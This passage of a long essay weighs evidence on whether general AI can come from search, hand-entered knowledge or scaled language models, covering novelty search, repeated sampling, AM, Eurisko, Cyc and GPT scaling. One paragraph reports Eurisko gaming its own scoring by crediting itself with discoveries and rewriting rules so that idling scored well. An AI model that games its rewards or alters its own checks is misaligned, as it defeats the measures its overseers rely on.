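McKubre-Jordens and Wilson (2020), in *Infinity in computable probability*, consider an experimenter who knows only the length of Shakespeare's works. She could try to list every string of that length, perhaps leaving out the ungrammatical ones. The complete list would contain Shakespeare's works, but she could not tell which entry was his.

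However, the objection applies only to tests that compare each attempt with a preset target. Dawkins later described programs that bred simulated spider webs and scored each web by how many flies it caught. Nobody gave these programs a design to copy, but they still produced webs similar to real ones. This shows that a search can succeed without a copy of the answer, but it doesn't settle Deutsch's doubt about whether anyone can write such a test for creative thought, which is a separate and harder question.

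### When the test points the wrong way

A test may also reward the wrong partial successes. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) compares this to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when people try to pull their fingers out. To get free, they first have to push their fingers further in, and a test that measured how far out the fingers were would count that as failure.

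Their main experiment used simulated robots in a maze. A small neural network steered each robot, using sensors that measured the distance to the walls and the direction of the goal. An evolutionary program bred the networks over many generations. In the ordinary version, a robot scored higher the closer it was to the goal when its time ran out. But the mazes had dead ends close to the goal, so robots that got stuck there scored well and had many offspring. To do better, their descendants first had to move away from the goal and score worse.

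The alternative, novelty search, chose parents without considering the goal. It scored each robot by how far its finishing point was from the nearest finishing points of other robots, past and present. Once several robots had ended up in a dead end, any other robot that finished there received a low score, so their descendants had to finish somewhere new to score well.

Both methods solved the easier maze in all 40 runs, but novelty search needed about 18,000 robots on average and the ordinary version about 56,000. In the harder maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 runs out of 40 and the ordinary version in only three. Choosing parents at random succeeded in four, so choosing them by their distance to the goal gave no advantage.

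This is awkward for anyone who plans to reach AGI by steadily raising a score. It may even give some support to unplanned programming, since thousands of people solving unrelated problems might produce a stepping stone that nobody aiming at AGI would have thought worth building. (The comparison is loose, because most programmers get paid for useful software and not for novelty.)

But novelty search still depended on people's choices. Lehman and Stanley chose to measure a robot's behaviour by where it finished, and their program still checked whether each robot had reached the goal, so that the search could stop when one did. The maze also limited what the robots could do. Lehman and Stanley recommend the method for problems where the setting restricts the possible behaviours and people have a natural way to describe them. Computer programs can differ from one another in endless pointless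 ways, and a search that rewarded all these differences might never reach intelligence.

### Large language monkeys

The odds also change when a language model replaces the random typist. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) took the theorem as a starting point for experiments. They gave a model the same problem up to 10,000 times and counted it as solved if any answer was correct. They call the share of problems solved this way coverage. Each attempt was independent, as in the theorem, so the model could not learn from its mistakes.

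Gemma-2B, a small model, solved 0.02 per cent of a set of competitive programming problems at the first attempt and 7.1 per cent within 10,000 attempts. On a set of mathematics problems, an even smaller model, Pythia-160M, went from 0.27 to 57 per cent. By comparison, a monkey typing at random on 50 keys has about a 1 in 10^510 chance of producing a particular 300-character program. Many different programs would solve the same problem, but no plausible number of them would make random typing likely to succeed. The models did so much better because they had learned from human writing which characters tend to follow which. On the programming problems, however, every Pythia model failed in all 10,000 attempts, perhaps because they had seen less code in training.

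The researchers also tested models on SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real faults in open-source software. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9 per cent of them with one attempt each and 56 per cent with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43 per cent with a single attempt. Five attempts by the DeepSeek model also fixed more faults than one attempt by GPT-4o, for less than a third of the price. So many cheap attempts can sometimes replace a better programmer, if something picks out the good ones.

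Coverage often grew along a smooth curve known as a power law, which made the gains from further attempts look predictable. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, noted that this was odd, because the chance of failing every attempt at a single problem falls exponentially, which is much faster than a power law. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem at each attempt, the chance that it fails k times in a row is (1 − p)^k. With p at 1 per cent, that chance is 37 per cent after 100 attempts and 0.004 per cent after 1,000.

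They found that both patterns were real. Each problem followed the exponential rule, but the problems differed widely in difficulty. Suppose one problem has a chance of 1 in 10 at each attempt, another 1 in 1,000 and a third 1 in 100,000. After 100 attempts the model has almost certainly solved the easiest one, after 10,000 the middle one as well, and after a million all three. With enough very hard problems in the right proportions, the average success rate rises slowly, following a power law. More exactly, its negative logarithm after k attempts shrinks in proportion to k^-b only if the density of problems with a very small chance p of success per attempt varies as p^(b−1).

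An average over many problems is therefore a poor guide to any single one. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct was right 27 per cent of the time on average across 128 mathematics problems. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96 per cent of them. The actual figure was 61 per cent, because the model hardly ever solved 44 of the problems. Building an AGI is one problem with its own value of p, and if that value is 1 in 10^301, nobody could infer it from a curve based on easier problems.

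Different models tend to fail on the same problems, so adding another model helps less than one might expect. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on individual mathematics problems. For the same reason, a million programmers with the same training may be equivalent to far fewer independent ones.

### Wrong answers that pass

On the mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues knew the correct answers, so they could tell when any of the 10,000 attempts at a problem was right. They also tried to pick the right answer without that knowledge, either by taking the most common answer or by using another model to score the attempts. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised the share of problems with at least one correct attempt from 82.9 to 98.44 per cent. The share solved by the best selection method rose only from 40.50 to 41.41 per cent,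 so even that method failed on more than half of the problems that had a correct attempt.

Programs are easier to check, because a computer can run them on examples. But a wrong program may get all the examples right. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) ran programs that had passed a standard set of tests through a much more thorough set. Weaker models' programs failed the second set more often. Even with unlimited attempts at passing the standard tests, some models would have been less accurate than GPT-4o with a single attempt. When a wrong program also did some harm, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and sometimes zero.

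Iyengar gives an exact formula for this limit. Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct, t the chance that the test accepts a correct attempt, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The chance that a given attempt is both correct and accepted is a = tp, and the chance that the test accepts it at all is s = a + f(1 − p). If the programmer submits one of the accepted attempts at random, the chance of success after N attempts is

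(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

As N grows, the second part approaches 1 and the chance of success approaches a/s. This limit falls as correct attempts become rarer, so the test has to be more accurate to compensate. For example, if 1 per cent of attempts are correct and the test accepts all of those along with 1 per cent of the wrong ones, the chance of success cannot rise above about 50 per cent. If only one attempt in a million is correct, the same test limits the chance of success to about 0.01 per cent.

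The worked example of a 1,000-bit program assumed a perfect test. With steps of 10 bits, one candidate in 1,024 is right. If the test also accepts 1 per cent of the wrong ones, an accepted step has only a 9 per cent chance of being correct, and the chance that all 100 steps are correct is about 1 in 10^105. If it accepts only one wrong candidate in a million, the chance that all 100 are correct rises to 90 per cent. A programmer who could repair earlier mistakes would do better, but only if a later test exposed them. Larger steps need a stricter test. For an accepted 100-bit step to have an even chance of being right, the test can accept no more than about one wrong candidate in 10^30.

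Better programmers still need better tests. Iyengar compared 17 models on one set of programming problems and found that the tests accepted 1.5 per cent of the wrong programs by the weak Vicuna-7B, compared with 31 per cent of those by GPT-4o. A strong model makes fewer mistakes, but the tests miss a larger share of them. This is compatible with the findings of Stroebl and colleagues, who measured the share of accepted programs that were wrong, not the share of wrong programs that were accepted.

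These models are now old, and newer ones solve many of the same problems on the first attempt, but the formula applies to any source of candidates. If a test never accepts a wrong answer, as with a program that checks formal proofs, more attempts can only help, but nobody has such a test for general intelligence.

### A proof that learning cannot do it

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues went further, claiming to prove that creating human-like intelligence by learning from data is intractable. Intractable means that the work grows so quickly with the size of the problem that no realistic amount of computing power is enough.

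They imagine an engineer who can use any machine learning method, present or future, and has perfect data about how people behave in different situations. She has to find a program of limited length that responds as a person might. The program only has to beat random guessing by more than a negligible amount.

The proof compares the engineer's task with another problem, in which someone receives examples of yes-or-no questions with their answers. Either a short program predicts the answers perfectly or no short program does better than chance, and the problem is to work out which. If the engineer had a fast method, she could apply it to these examples and test the resulting program on fresh ones. Whether the program beat chance would show whether the answers were predictable, so her method would solve the problem quickly. Most mathematicians believe that no method can do this, so van Rooij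 and her colleagues conclude that she has no such method.

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data. The hard problem is difficult because its examples may follow almost any pattern, including some that seem designed to defeat a learner. The engineer only has to learn from human behaviour, which may be much more regular. To repair the proof, somebody would have to define "human-like" precisely and show that human-like data is hard to learn from. They would also have to consider the learning system, since every system learns some patterns more easily than others, and one that suits human behaviour might learn it quickly.

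Guerzhoy's objection is strong, because worst-case results often don't predict how hard ordinary cases are. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest showed in the late 1980s that training a neural network with only three units is intractable in the worst case, assuming the same widely held belief about hard problems. Engineers now routinely train networks with billions of connections, because the data they care about is not the worst case. Language models also predict human writing far better than chance, which is roughly what the proof requires of the engineer's program. These models can't refute a theorem about how the work grows as problems get larger, but they make it doubtful that human behaviour is the kind of data the theorem needs.

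## Eurisko and Cyc, the nearest things to a trial by hand

In the 1970s Douglas Lenat, a doctoral student at Stanford, found a subject in which small changes to programs often led to something interesting. His program AM, short for Automated Mathematician, started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, and looked for new concepts worth studying. AM eventually stopped finding them, and Lenat spent the rest of his career trying to understand why. He wrote Eurisko, a program that could change its own rules, and in 1984 began Cyc, a project whose staff have been writing down common sense by hand ever since.

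### AM and the right language

AM stored each concept's definition as a short program in Lisp. Lisp programs have the same form as the data they work on, so one program can easily edit another. AM kept a list of possible tasks, chose the highest-scoring one and applied the heuristics that fitted it. One heuristic was to try a looser version of any concept that had very few examples.

For example, two lists are defined as equal if their first items match and the rest of one equals the rest of the other. Deleting the condition about the first items turns the definition into a test of whether two lists have the same length, which is close to the idea of number. AM reportedly got from set theory to the natural numbers, the primes and Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above two is the sum of two primes.

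AM then slowed down. By Lenat's count, each discovery used about two dozen heuristics and each heuristic contributed to about two dozen discoveries, so a few hundred heuristics produced only a few hundred discoveries. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), attributed the limit to AM's inability to find new heuristics for the fields it opened up.

They also explained why AM had done so well before that. Many useful mathematical ideas have short definitions in Lisp, so a small change to one definition often produces another useful idea. Whoever chose Lisp had therefore done part of the search in advance. When Lenat made the same kinds of change to heuristics, which he had also written in Lisp, the results were almost always useless, because nobody had a language that suited heuristics as well as Lisp suited mathematics.

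It is hard to say how much AM did by itself. Lenat regularly stopped it to look at its results, and he supplied names such as "prime numbers" when he recognised a concept. Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued in 1984 that Lenat's published description could not account for what the program had done. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a success for AI but a methodological failure, because nobody had done the follow-up studies that would explain why it worked and where it failed.

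### Eurisko

Lenat's next program, Eurisko, searched for heuristics as well as concepts. He wrote it in a new language that divided each rule into many named parts, such as its conditions, actions and record of past success, so a change to one part was more likely to leave a rule that still made sense.

*Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes the program's most famous success, at a tournament of the war game Traveller in San Mateo, California, in July 1981. Each player designed a space fleet on a budget of one trillion imaginary credits, weighing some fifty factors for every ship. Most entrants brought about 20 large ships. Eurisko's fleet had 96, of which 75 were slow and heavily armoured and carried many small missiles. A round of fighting destroyed about 15 of Eurisko's ships and five of the opponent's. At that rate the opponent would have nothing left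 after four rounds, while Eurisko would still have 36 ships, so most opponents resigned almost at once. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Lenat won again with a new design from Eurisko.

Fleet design suited this method because a simulated battle is a quick test that needs no target design. But every morning Lenat went through the night's results, removed rules he thought were bad and added others. He credited the 1981 victory 60 per cent to himself and 40 per cent to Eurisko. His opponent in the final had also designed a fleet of heavily armoured ships with few large weapons, so people could find most of the winning design without Eurisko.

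Eurisko also exploited its own scoring. One new rule soon had nearly the highest possible score, and Lenat at first couldn't see why. The rule was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule produced a valuable conjecture. On some nights the program changed its rules so that avoiding errors counted for as much as making discoveries, and then did nothing until morning. Lenat had to put some of the code where the program couldn't alter it.

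Eurisko slowed down too. It found new heuristics by applying heuristics about heuristics, which stopped producing anything useful after a dozen or so uses. Lenat could have added another layer, but he expected the same thing to happen there.

Lenat never published the code, so other people had trouble checking any of this. Ken Haase built a reimplementation called Cyrano at MIT in the 1980s, and it did get from set theory to numbers. But Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, noted that AM's apparent promise had not led to a generation of automated super-mathematicians. Despite Cyrano, the post *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009) complained that nobody had confirmed Lenat's results, and its author could not work out Eurisko's main loop from the paper he had. The code for both of Lenat's programs turned up in a Stanford archive after his death in 2023.

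### Why Lenat blamed missing knowledge

Lenat asked why people don't run out of new ideas in the same way. He concluded that they can draw analogies from an enormous stock of everyday knowledge. A doctor, for example, might think of surrounding an infection the way an army surrounds a town. In WIRED's *CYC-O* (1994), he said that in about 1983 he had noticed almost every subfield of AI "hitting the same brick wall", a lack of common sense.

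That doesn't follow from the experiments alone. Lenat and Brown had themselves blamed a poor match between the language and the subject, and a better language for heuristics might have kept Eurisko going longer. Lenat had stronger evidence from expert systems, where adding knowledge had plainly helped.

Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), used the example of Dendral, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. For one formula there were 42,867,912 conceivable structures. Chemists' knowledge of how many bonds each atom can form cut these to 14,715,814. Rules for reading one kind of measurement left 1,284,792, some basic chemistry left 1,074,648, and rules for reading a second kind of measurement left one. A computer 43 million times faster could have found the same answer by trying every structure, but it was easier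 to get the knowledge from chemists.

They proposed three thresholds of knowledge for any task. The first is the minimum a program needs to state the problem. From there to the second, the level of a competent practitioner, each new piece of knowledge helps more than the last. Past the second, extra knowledge mostly covers rare cases, and past the third, the level of the best experts, it helps even less. Many narrow jobs needed only 50 to 1,000 rules for competence.

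Expert systems still failed outside their narrow jobs. For example, Lenat and Feigenbaum imagined a skin disease program that diagnosed a rusty car with measles. Their Breadth Hypothesis was that people cope better in unfamiliar situations because they can fall back on more general knowledge or compare the problem with something very different. They admitted that they had less evidence for this than for the value of specialist knowledge. They guessed that writers assume their readers already know hundreds of thousands of things about the world, perhaps a few million.

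They also proposed that intelligent behaviour needs no undiscovered reasoning method, since methods of reasoning are themselves just more knowledge. If so, programmers could reach AGI by writing down enough of what people know, without waiting for an insight. Few supporters of the effort view have stated it so clearly or tried to test it.

### How Cyc works

Lenat started Cyc at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. The first plan was to enter 400 encyclopaedia articles by hand and then 30,000 more, which he expected to take about 150 person-years. His team soon realised that they needed the knowledge encyclopaedias leave out because everybody already has it. Lenat (1995) gives examples in *CYC*: you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

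Ontologists, the staff who enter such facts, write them in CycL, a language based on formal logic. To record that surgeons are doctors, an ontologist writes something like (genls Surgeon Doctor), where "genls" means that the second category includes the first. Cyc had about a thousand occupations by 1995. Writing a rule for every pair that rarely goes together, such as surgeon and mason, would have added about a million rules. The ontologists instead wrote one rule, that two occupations are usually unrelated unless one is a special case of the other.

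If someone asks whether Maria, a surgeon, is also a plumber, Cyc looks up her occupation, checks whether either job is a kind of the other, finds that neither is, and applies the rule. It returns "probably not", along with the steps that led to that answer. If someone has entered the fact that Maria is also a plumber, that specific fact overrides the general rule. Nearly all of Cyc's assertions are defaults like this one. Each also belongs to a context. For example, you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, but this doesn't hold during heart surgery.

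A single general method of logical inference was far too slow for so many assertions. Cycorp, the company that took over the project in the mid-1990s, ended up with more than 1,100 specialised reasoning programs, which post partial results in a shared workspace for the others to use. When Cyc failed to answer a question in time, ontologists asked a human expert how they had solved it and wrote the expert's shortcut into the system. By 2010 Cycorp had switched off the general method because Cyc ran faster without it.

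Cyc differs from Yudkowsky's table of sums because its rule about occupations covers about half a million pairs of occupations and applies to new pairs as people add more, though a person still had to think of the rule.

### The date when it would start to learn

Lenat intended people to enter about a million assertions by hand, which he compared to priming a pump. These were supposed to let Cyc learn the rest by reading and conversation, with less and less help from people. Once it had caught up with human knowledge, it would do experiments of its own.

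The date kept moving, and so did the amount of knowledge that Cyc was supposed to need:

| Date of forecast | Assertions at the time | What Lenat expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | About 1 million | Reading would become easier than entry by hand in 1994 or 1995, at about 10 million facts |
| 1995 | About 1 million | Cyc was nearing the transition, with high hopes for learning and language over the next ten years |
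| 2001 | 1.5 million | 100 million assertions by 2007 and everything humanity knows by 2011 |
| 2015 | 15 million | The pump was 95 per cent primed |

In 2016 Lenat spoke of the "doneness" of Cyc and said that most of what remained to add was specialist knowledge. By 2022 it had about 30 million assertions. A year later, in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Gary Marcus wrote that people still checked every new assertion by hand to see whether it was correct, general enough and in the right context.

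### What 2,000 person-years bought

Lenat's own 1995 report is the best source for Cyc's early years, and gives about a million handwritten assertions, 100,000 concepts and 100 person-years of work. For the whole project, Yuxi Liu's *Cyc* (2025) gives 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. These totals are less certain because Cycorp published so little that Liu pieced the history together from talks, interviews and old web pages.

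Turing had allowed 3,000 programmer-years for his machine, and Cyc took about two-thirds of that. Cyc may also have reached the size he had in mind. Picking one concept out of 100,000 takes about 17 binary digits, so if a typical assertion links three concepts, 30 million assertions come to about 1.5 billion digits, compared with Turing's one billion. The comparison is rough and leaves out Cyc's reasoning programs, but it puts the project at about the scale Turing described, and Cyc can't hold an ordinary conversation.

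If the pump had led Cyc to take over most of the work, output per person should have risen many times over. But the staff averaged about 10,000 assertions per person-year up to 1995 and 15,000 over the whole project, or 40 and 60 per working day. Liu does find that new assertions became about seven times cheaper after 2015, but by then many of them were business rules that clients had already written down, which are easier to enter than common sense.

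Cyc was still useful. Cycorp stayed in business for decades, with perhaps half its income before 2010 coming from contracts with the military and intelligence agencies. For one of these contracts, it built a database of more than 2,000 terrorists and 6,500 attacks that analysts could query in restricted English. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes work with the Cleveland Clinic, where doctors looking for patients for clinical studies could type requests such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (an operation to drain fluid from around the heart).

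The hospital project is the best evidence for the Breadth Hypothesis. Lenat said it needed 120,000 new assertions, about 0.5 per cent of the total, and that 95 per cent of the assertions Cyc used to answer the doctors were already there. If that is right, general knowledge did carry over to a new job. But the figures are his own, and nobody has shown that a conventional database with a good search program would have done worse. Some former employees have said anonymously that much of what clients saw came from algorithms programmers had written for the particular project rather than from common-sense reasoning.

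Independent tests could have settled this, but there were hardly any. Ernest Davis and Marcus complained in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc. Davis wrote the next year that most AI researchers considered it an elaborate failure, and that anyone asked to name something interesting done with it would be largely at a loss.

### Three explanations for the failure

In *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991), a reply to a longer version of Lenat and Feigenbaum's paper, the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith argued that the plan was wrong in principle. He objected that Lenat and Feigenbaum went straight from very broad claims about knowledge to estimates of how many facts to enter, with almost no theory of how a machine could mean anything by those facts. An encyclopaedia is informative because its readers already live in the world it describes.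 What a statement means depends on who is using it, when, and for what purpose. For instance, someone who knows that a meeting starts at four also has to know that it is now ten to four and time to leave. On this view, adding more entries would never enable the machine to understand them as a reader does.

Cyc's history supports part of this. Lenat's team started with facts that were supposed to hold everywhere and had to add contexts later. By 2010 Cyc had more than 20,000 contexts in a hierarchy up to 50 levels deep, and a trained ontologist could take several minutes to choose the right one for a new fact. Trying to write down how meaning depends on circumstances kept giving the team more to write. Smith's emphasis on taking part in the world looks weaker now that language models have learned a good deal of common sense from text, although they didn't get it from hand-coded statements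 either.

One can believe that common sense can be stored in a computer and still think Lenat chose the wrong form for it. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, agrees wholeheartedly that AI needs a lot of built-in knowledge of the world, but treats how to encode it as a separate question. Lenat used statements of logic from which a computer derives conclusions, which Wolfram calls a very classic approach that Aristotle and Leibniz would have recognised.

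Logic caused the most trouble with language. By about 2000, Cyc could turn its assertions into stiff but correct English, but it never translated ordinary English into CycL well enough to learn by reading. In a 2006 test, about half of the sentences the system gathered and translated were correct. Liu suspects that much of what sentences convey cannot be translated into a language like CycL. The software company ABBYY had similar trouble. It spent more than $80 million on translating through a universal language of concepts, but by the early 2010s it could not compete with Google's statistical method.

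Lenat had always said that a machine needs common sense before it can understand language. In their 2023 paper, he and Marcus proposed that language models should help with the translation into CycL, while Cyc checked the models' claims and supplied explicit reasoning. The two may work well together, but Lenat was now hoping to get language understanding from systems that had learned it without Cyc's kind of knowledge. That is hard to reconcile with his original reason for entering the knowledge first.

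A defender of Cyc can also argue that it was still too small. Its assertions have doubled about every six years, so it would reach 100 million, Lenat's figure for what a typical person knows, in the early 2030s. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025) says that the goal of a comprehensive, multi-purpose store of knowledge "still persists in AI". The threshold could be 100 million, but Lenat first put it at one million and then at ten million, and Cyc passed both without starting to learn by itself. The low output per person gives no sign that it was getting close. Anyone who now names a higher figure should also say what Cyc ought to be able to do at half that size.

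The evidence favours the explanation that Cyc's knowledge was in the wrong form over the other two. It accounts for the slow reasoning, the endless contexts and the trouble with English without assuming that machines can't store common sense. This conclusion is awkward for Lenat, because he and Brown had already found that AM worked only while its language suited its subject.

### How far Cyc tests the claim

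Cyc was built incrementally, through millions of small additions over four decades, but it was planned. Lenat had a theory that intelligence depends almost entirely on explicit knowledge, and he made everyone use one language and one system of categories. He rejected the idea that AGI would emerge gradually from many small, separate expert systems, because each one simplifies the world differently and they can't be joined together later. So Cyc's failure is much stronger evidence against his theory than against programming without a theory and keeping whatever works.

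Cyc does count against the version of the effort view that relies mainly on Hanson's mass of content, because it shows that 2,000 person-years of content in logical form is not enough. It also shows the problem with being able to check each step but not the overall direction. The ontologists could tell whether a new assertion was true and whether Cyc answered a client's question, but they had no measure of how close it was to learning by itself, whereas Eurisko could at least be tested in mock battles.

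The more confident someone was that Cyc would work, the more its failure should change their mind. Lenat wrote in 1995 that he had started out knowing there was little chance of success, and the profile *Doug Lenat* quotes him as saying that people should take a 2 to 10 per cent chance of dramatically affecting the world when one comes along. A person in 1984 might have given his hypothesis a 50 per cent chance of being true, and Cyc a 10 per cent chance of working if it was true and none if it was false. After the failure, that person should still give the hypothesis 47 per cent. If they had instead shared the confidence of Lenat's later forecasts, and given Cyc a 90 per cent chance of working if the hypothesis was true, they should now give the hypothesis 9 per cent.

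## How language models came by general abilities

Within months of training on text, language models picked up a good deal of the common sense that Cyc's staff had been entering by hand. They also learned to translate, summarise, answer questions and write programs. No earlier systems could do so many different things, so the history of language models is the best evidence so far on whether general abilities have to be planned and whether they develop in small steps.

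### A network built for translation

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, a type of neural network that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) while working on translation. The best translation programs of the time were mostly recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time and keep a running summary. Such a network can't start on the tenth word until it has finished the ninth, so it makes poor use of chips that can do thousands of calculations at once.

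A transformer works on all the words of a sentence together. For each word it calculates three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the word's query with every word's key to get a score for each pair, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to average the values. In "the dog lost its collar", the network can learn to give "dog" a high weight when it deals with "its". If Q, K and V are tables of all the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of each key, the calculation is

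softmax(QKᵀ / √d) × V,

where softmax is the function that turns scores into weights. Every layer of the network does this several times in parallel, and each parallel copy is a "head".

This mechanism, attention, already existed as an addition to recurrent networks. The new idea was to remove the recurrent part. The team worked out many of the details by trial and error, and the paper credits one member with tuning and evaluating "countless model variants". Translation got worse with either one head per layer or 32. Two ways of marking word order gave nearly identical results. The team divided the scores by √d because they suspected that large scores would stall learning.

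Vaswani and colleagues trained the larger of their two translation networks for three and a half days on eight graphics chips. It beat the best earlier English-to-German systems by more than two points on BLEU, which scores a translation by its overlap with human ones. A smaller transformer also did well at analysing English grammar, with little tuning. They planned to try images, audio and video, and to make the network produce its output less sequentially, but did not list AGI among their plans.

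### Tasks that nobody programmed

OpenAI, a company whose founders did want to build AGI, used the transformer for something broader. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) complained that machine learning was producing "narrow experts", when they wanted "competent generalists". Each new skill needed its own set of examples. The two most ambitious attempts to train one system on many tasks had covered only 10 and 17 combinations of dataset and goal. Radford and colleagues thought generality might take hundreds or thousands of these combinations, which people would struggle to make by hand. Anyone building a mind out of Hanson's thousands of tools would face the same problem.

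The web is already full of demonstrations of tasks such as translation. A news story may quote a politician in French and then give the English. A model that could translate would be better at predicting the English. Radford and his colleagues speculated that a large enough model would begin to learn such tasks just by learning to predict text.

The training works like this:

1. A program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2, the model in the paper, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.
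2. The network reads a stretch of text and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.
3. The program checks which token really came next. The loss, or penalty, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to that token.
4. Calculus shows, for each of the network's adjustable numbers (its parameters), whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the loss. The program changes them all a little in the better direction.
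5. The program moves on to more text and does the same again.

A network that gives every token the same probability has a loss of about 10.8. If it gives the correct token a 1 in 8 chance, the loss is about 2.1. The loss is a much more informative test than the weasel program's, because it responds to slight improvements and calculus shows which way to move every parameter. Nobody has to mark the network's predictions, because the text contains the correct tokens. It turned out that a network can reduce its loss by acquiring general abilities, even though the loss doesn't measure intelligence and so doesn't meet Deutsch's demand for a specification.

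GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on about 8 million web pages. To get pages of reasonable quality, the researchers used those linked in Reddit posts that had earned at least three points from other users. On a test of reading comprehension, GPT-2 matched or beat three of four comparison systems without using the test's 127,000 training examples. It could also translate and summarise text, but OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that it scored far below specialised systems on such tasks and sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water.

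The researchers trained models of four sizes, and the larger ones generally did better. Even the largest had not learned all it could from its training text. OpenAI described GPT-2 as a "direct scale-up" of its previous model, with more than ten times the parameters and training data, and expected further gains from more computing power. So by early 2019 the company was making its models larger on purpose.

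These results led OpenAI to build GPT-3, which was about a hundred times larger than GPT-2, according to *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023). The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that GPT-3 used the same kind of transformer as GPT-2. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) presents the 175-billion-parameter model as a test of a hypothesis about in-context learning, which means picking up a task from the prompt.

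A user can give GPT-3 three English words, each followed by its French translation, and then a fourth English word. The model calculates which tokens are likely to come next, as it did in training. The most likely continuation of such a list is the French for the fourth word, so the model translates it. Its parameters don't change, and it retains nothing from the examples once the prompt is gone.

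The researchers tested GPT-3 with an instruction alone, with one example, and with as many examples as would fit in the prompt, usually 10 to 100. Averaged over 42 tests, performance rose with model size in all three conditions, and rose faster when the prompt contained examples. By improving one thing, the prediction of text, OpenAI had improved dozens of other abilities. The Dreyfus brothers' monkey analogy seems to rule out this kind of repeated transfer.

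### What people designed and what they did not

Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, stresses how much human work goes into language models. People choose the training data, the number and type of layers, the connections between them, the training task and the measure of progress, and they write the prompts. By his count, the machine only adjusts the parameters. He concludes that people have solved the hard part of every problem before the machine starts.

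But that one contribution is very large. If each of GPT-3's parameters takes 16 binary digits, the model holds 2.8 trillion digits, 2,800 times as many as Turing allowed for his program. Typing them at his pace of a thousand digits a day would take 11 million programmer-years. Those digits hold nearly everything that distinguishes GPT-3 from an untrained network that produces gibberish, and nobody chose them individually.

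No one designed the mechanisms inside these models either. Vaswani and colleagues found attention heads in their trained translation network that seemed to link the word "its" to the thing it referred to. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic, another AI company, described "induction heads", which find an earlier appearance of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. These heads formed early in training, at the same time as the models abruptly got better at in-context learning. The evidence that they cause much of that learning is strong for small models and weaker for large ones.

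Users discovered some abilities even later. According to *Dive into Deep Learning*, researchers found in 2022 that adding "Let's think step by step" before the answer made large models noticeably better at reasoning problems. OpenAI had not built GPT-3 to respond to that sentence.

Language models were therefore only partly planned. From 2019 OpenAI wanted general abilities and had a reason to expect them from predicting text. But that reason was a guess about where to find training examples. The researchers could not use it to explain how translation or reasoning works, or to predict which abilities a larger model would have.

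### Growth by formula

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained many models of different sizes and found that the loss fell along smooth curves as they increased the parameters, the data or the computation. Details such as the number of layers mattered much less. A company could now train small models and extend the curve to estimate the loss of a model costing millions of dollars before paying for it.

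Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the recipe. With N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens, they estimated the loss as

L = 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28 + 1.69.

The last number is the error that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. For a model of that size, the formula adds 0.06 for limited size and 0.25 for limited data, giving a total of 2.00. GPT-3 was too big for the amount of text it was trained on. A model with 50 billion parameters, trained on about a trillion tokens, would have needed the same computation and reached 1.96. Developers who followed Kaplan's recipe had been using too much of their computation on size. The new advice was to increase size and data equally, which became known as Chinchilla scaling after DeepMind's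 model.

These formulas come from fitting curves to experiments, so they let developers plan the growth of their models but didn't explain intelligence. They also predict only the loss, and nobody could tell from a drop of 0.04 what new abilities a model would have.

### The bitter lesson

A month after GPT-2 appeared, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of methods by which programs learn from rewards, published a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that throughout the history of AI, methods that can use more computation had beaten methods that build in human knowledge. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers put what they knew into their programs. This helped at first and satisfied the researchers, but progress then stalled, and simpler programs that relied on massive search or learning overtook theirs. He thought the contents of minds were hopelessly complex,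 so researchers should build in only methods that can discover those contents.

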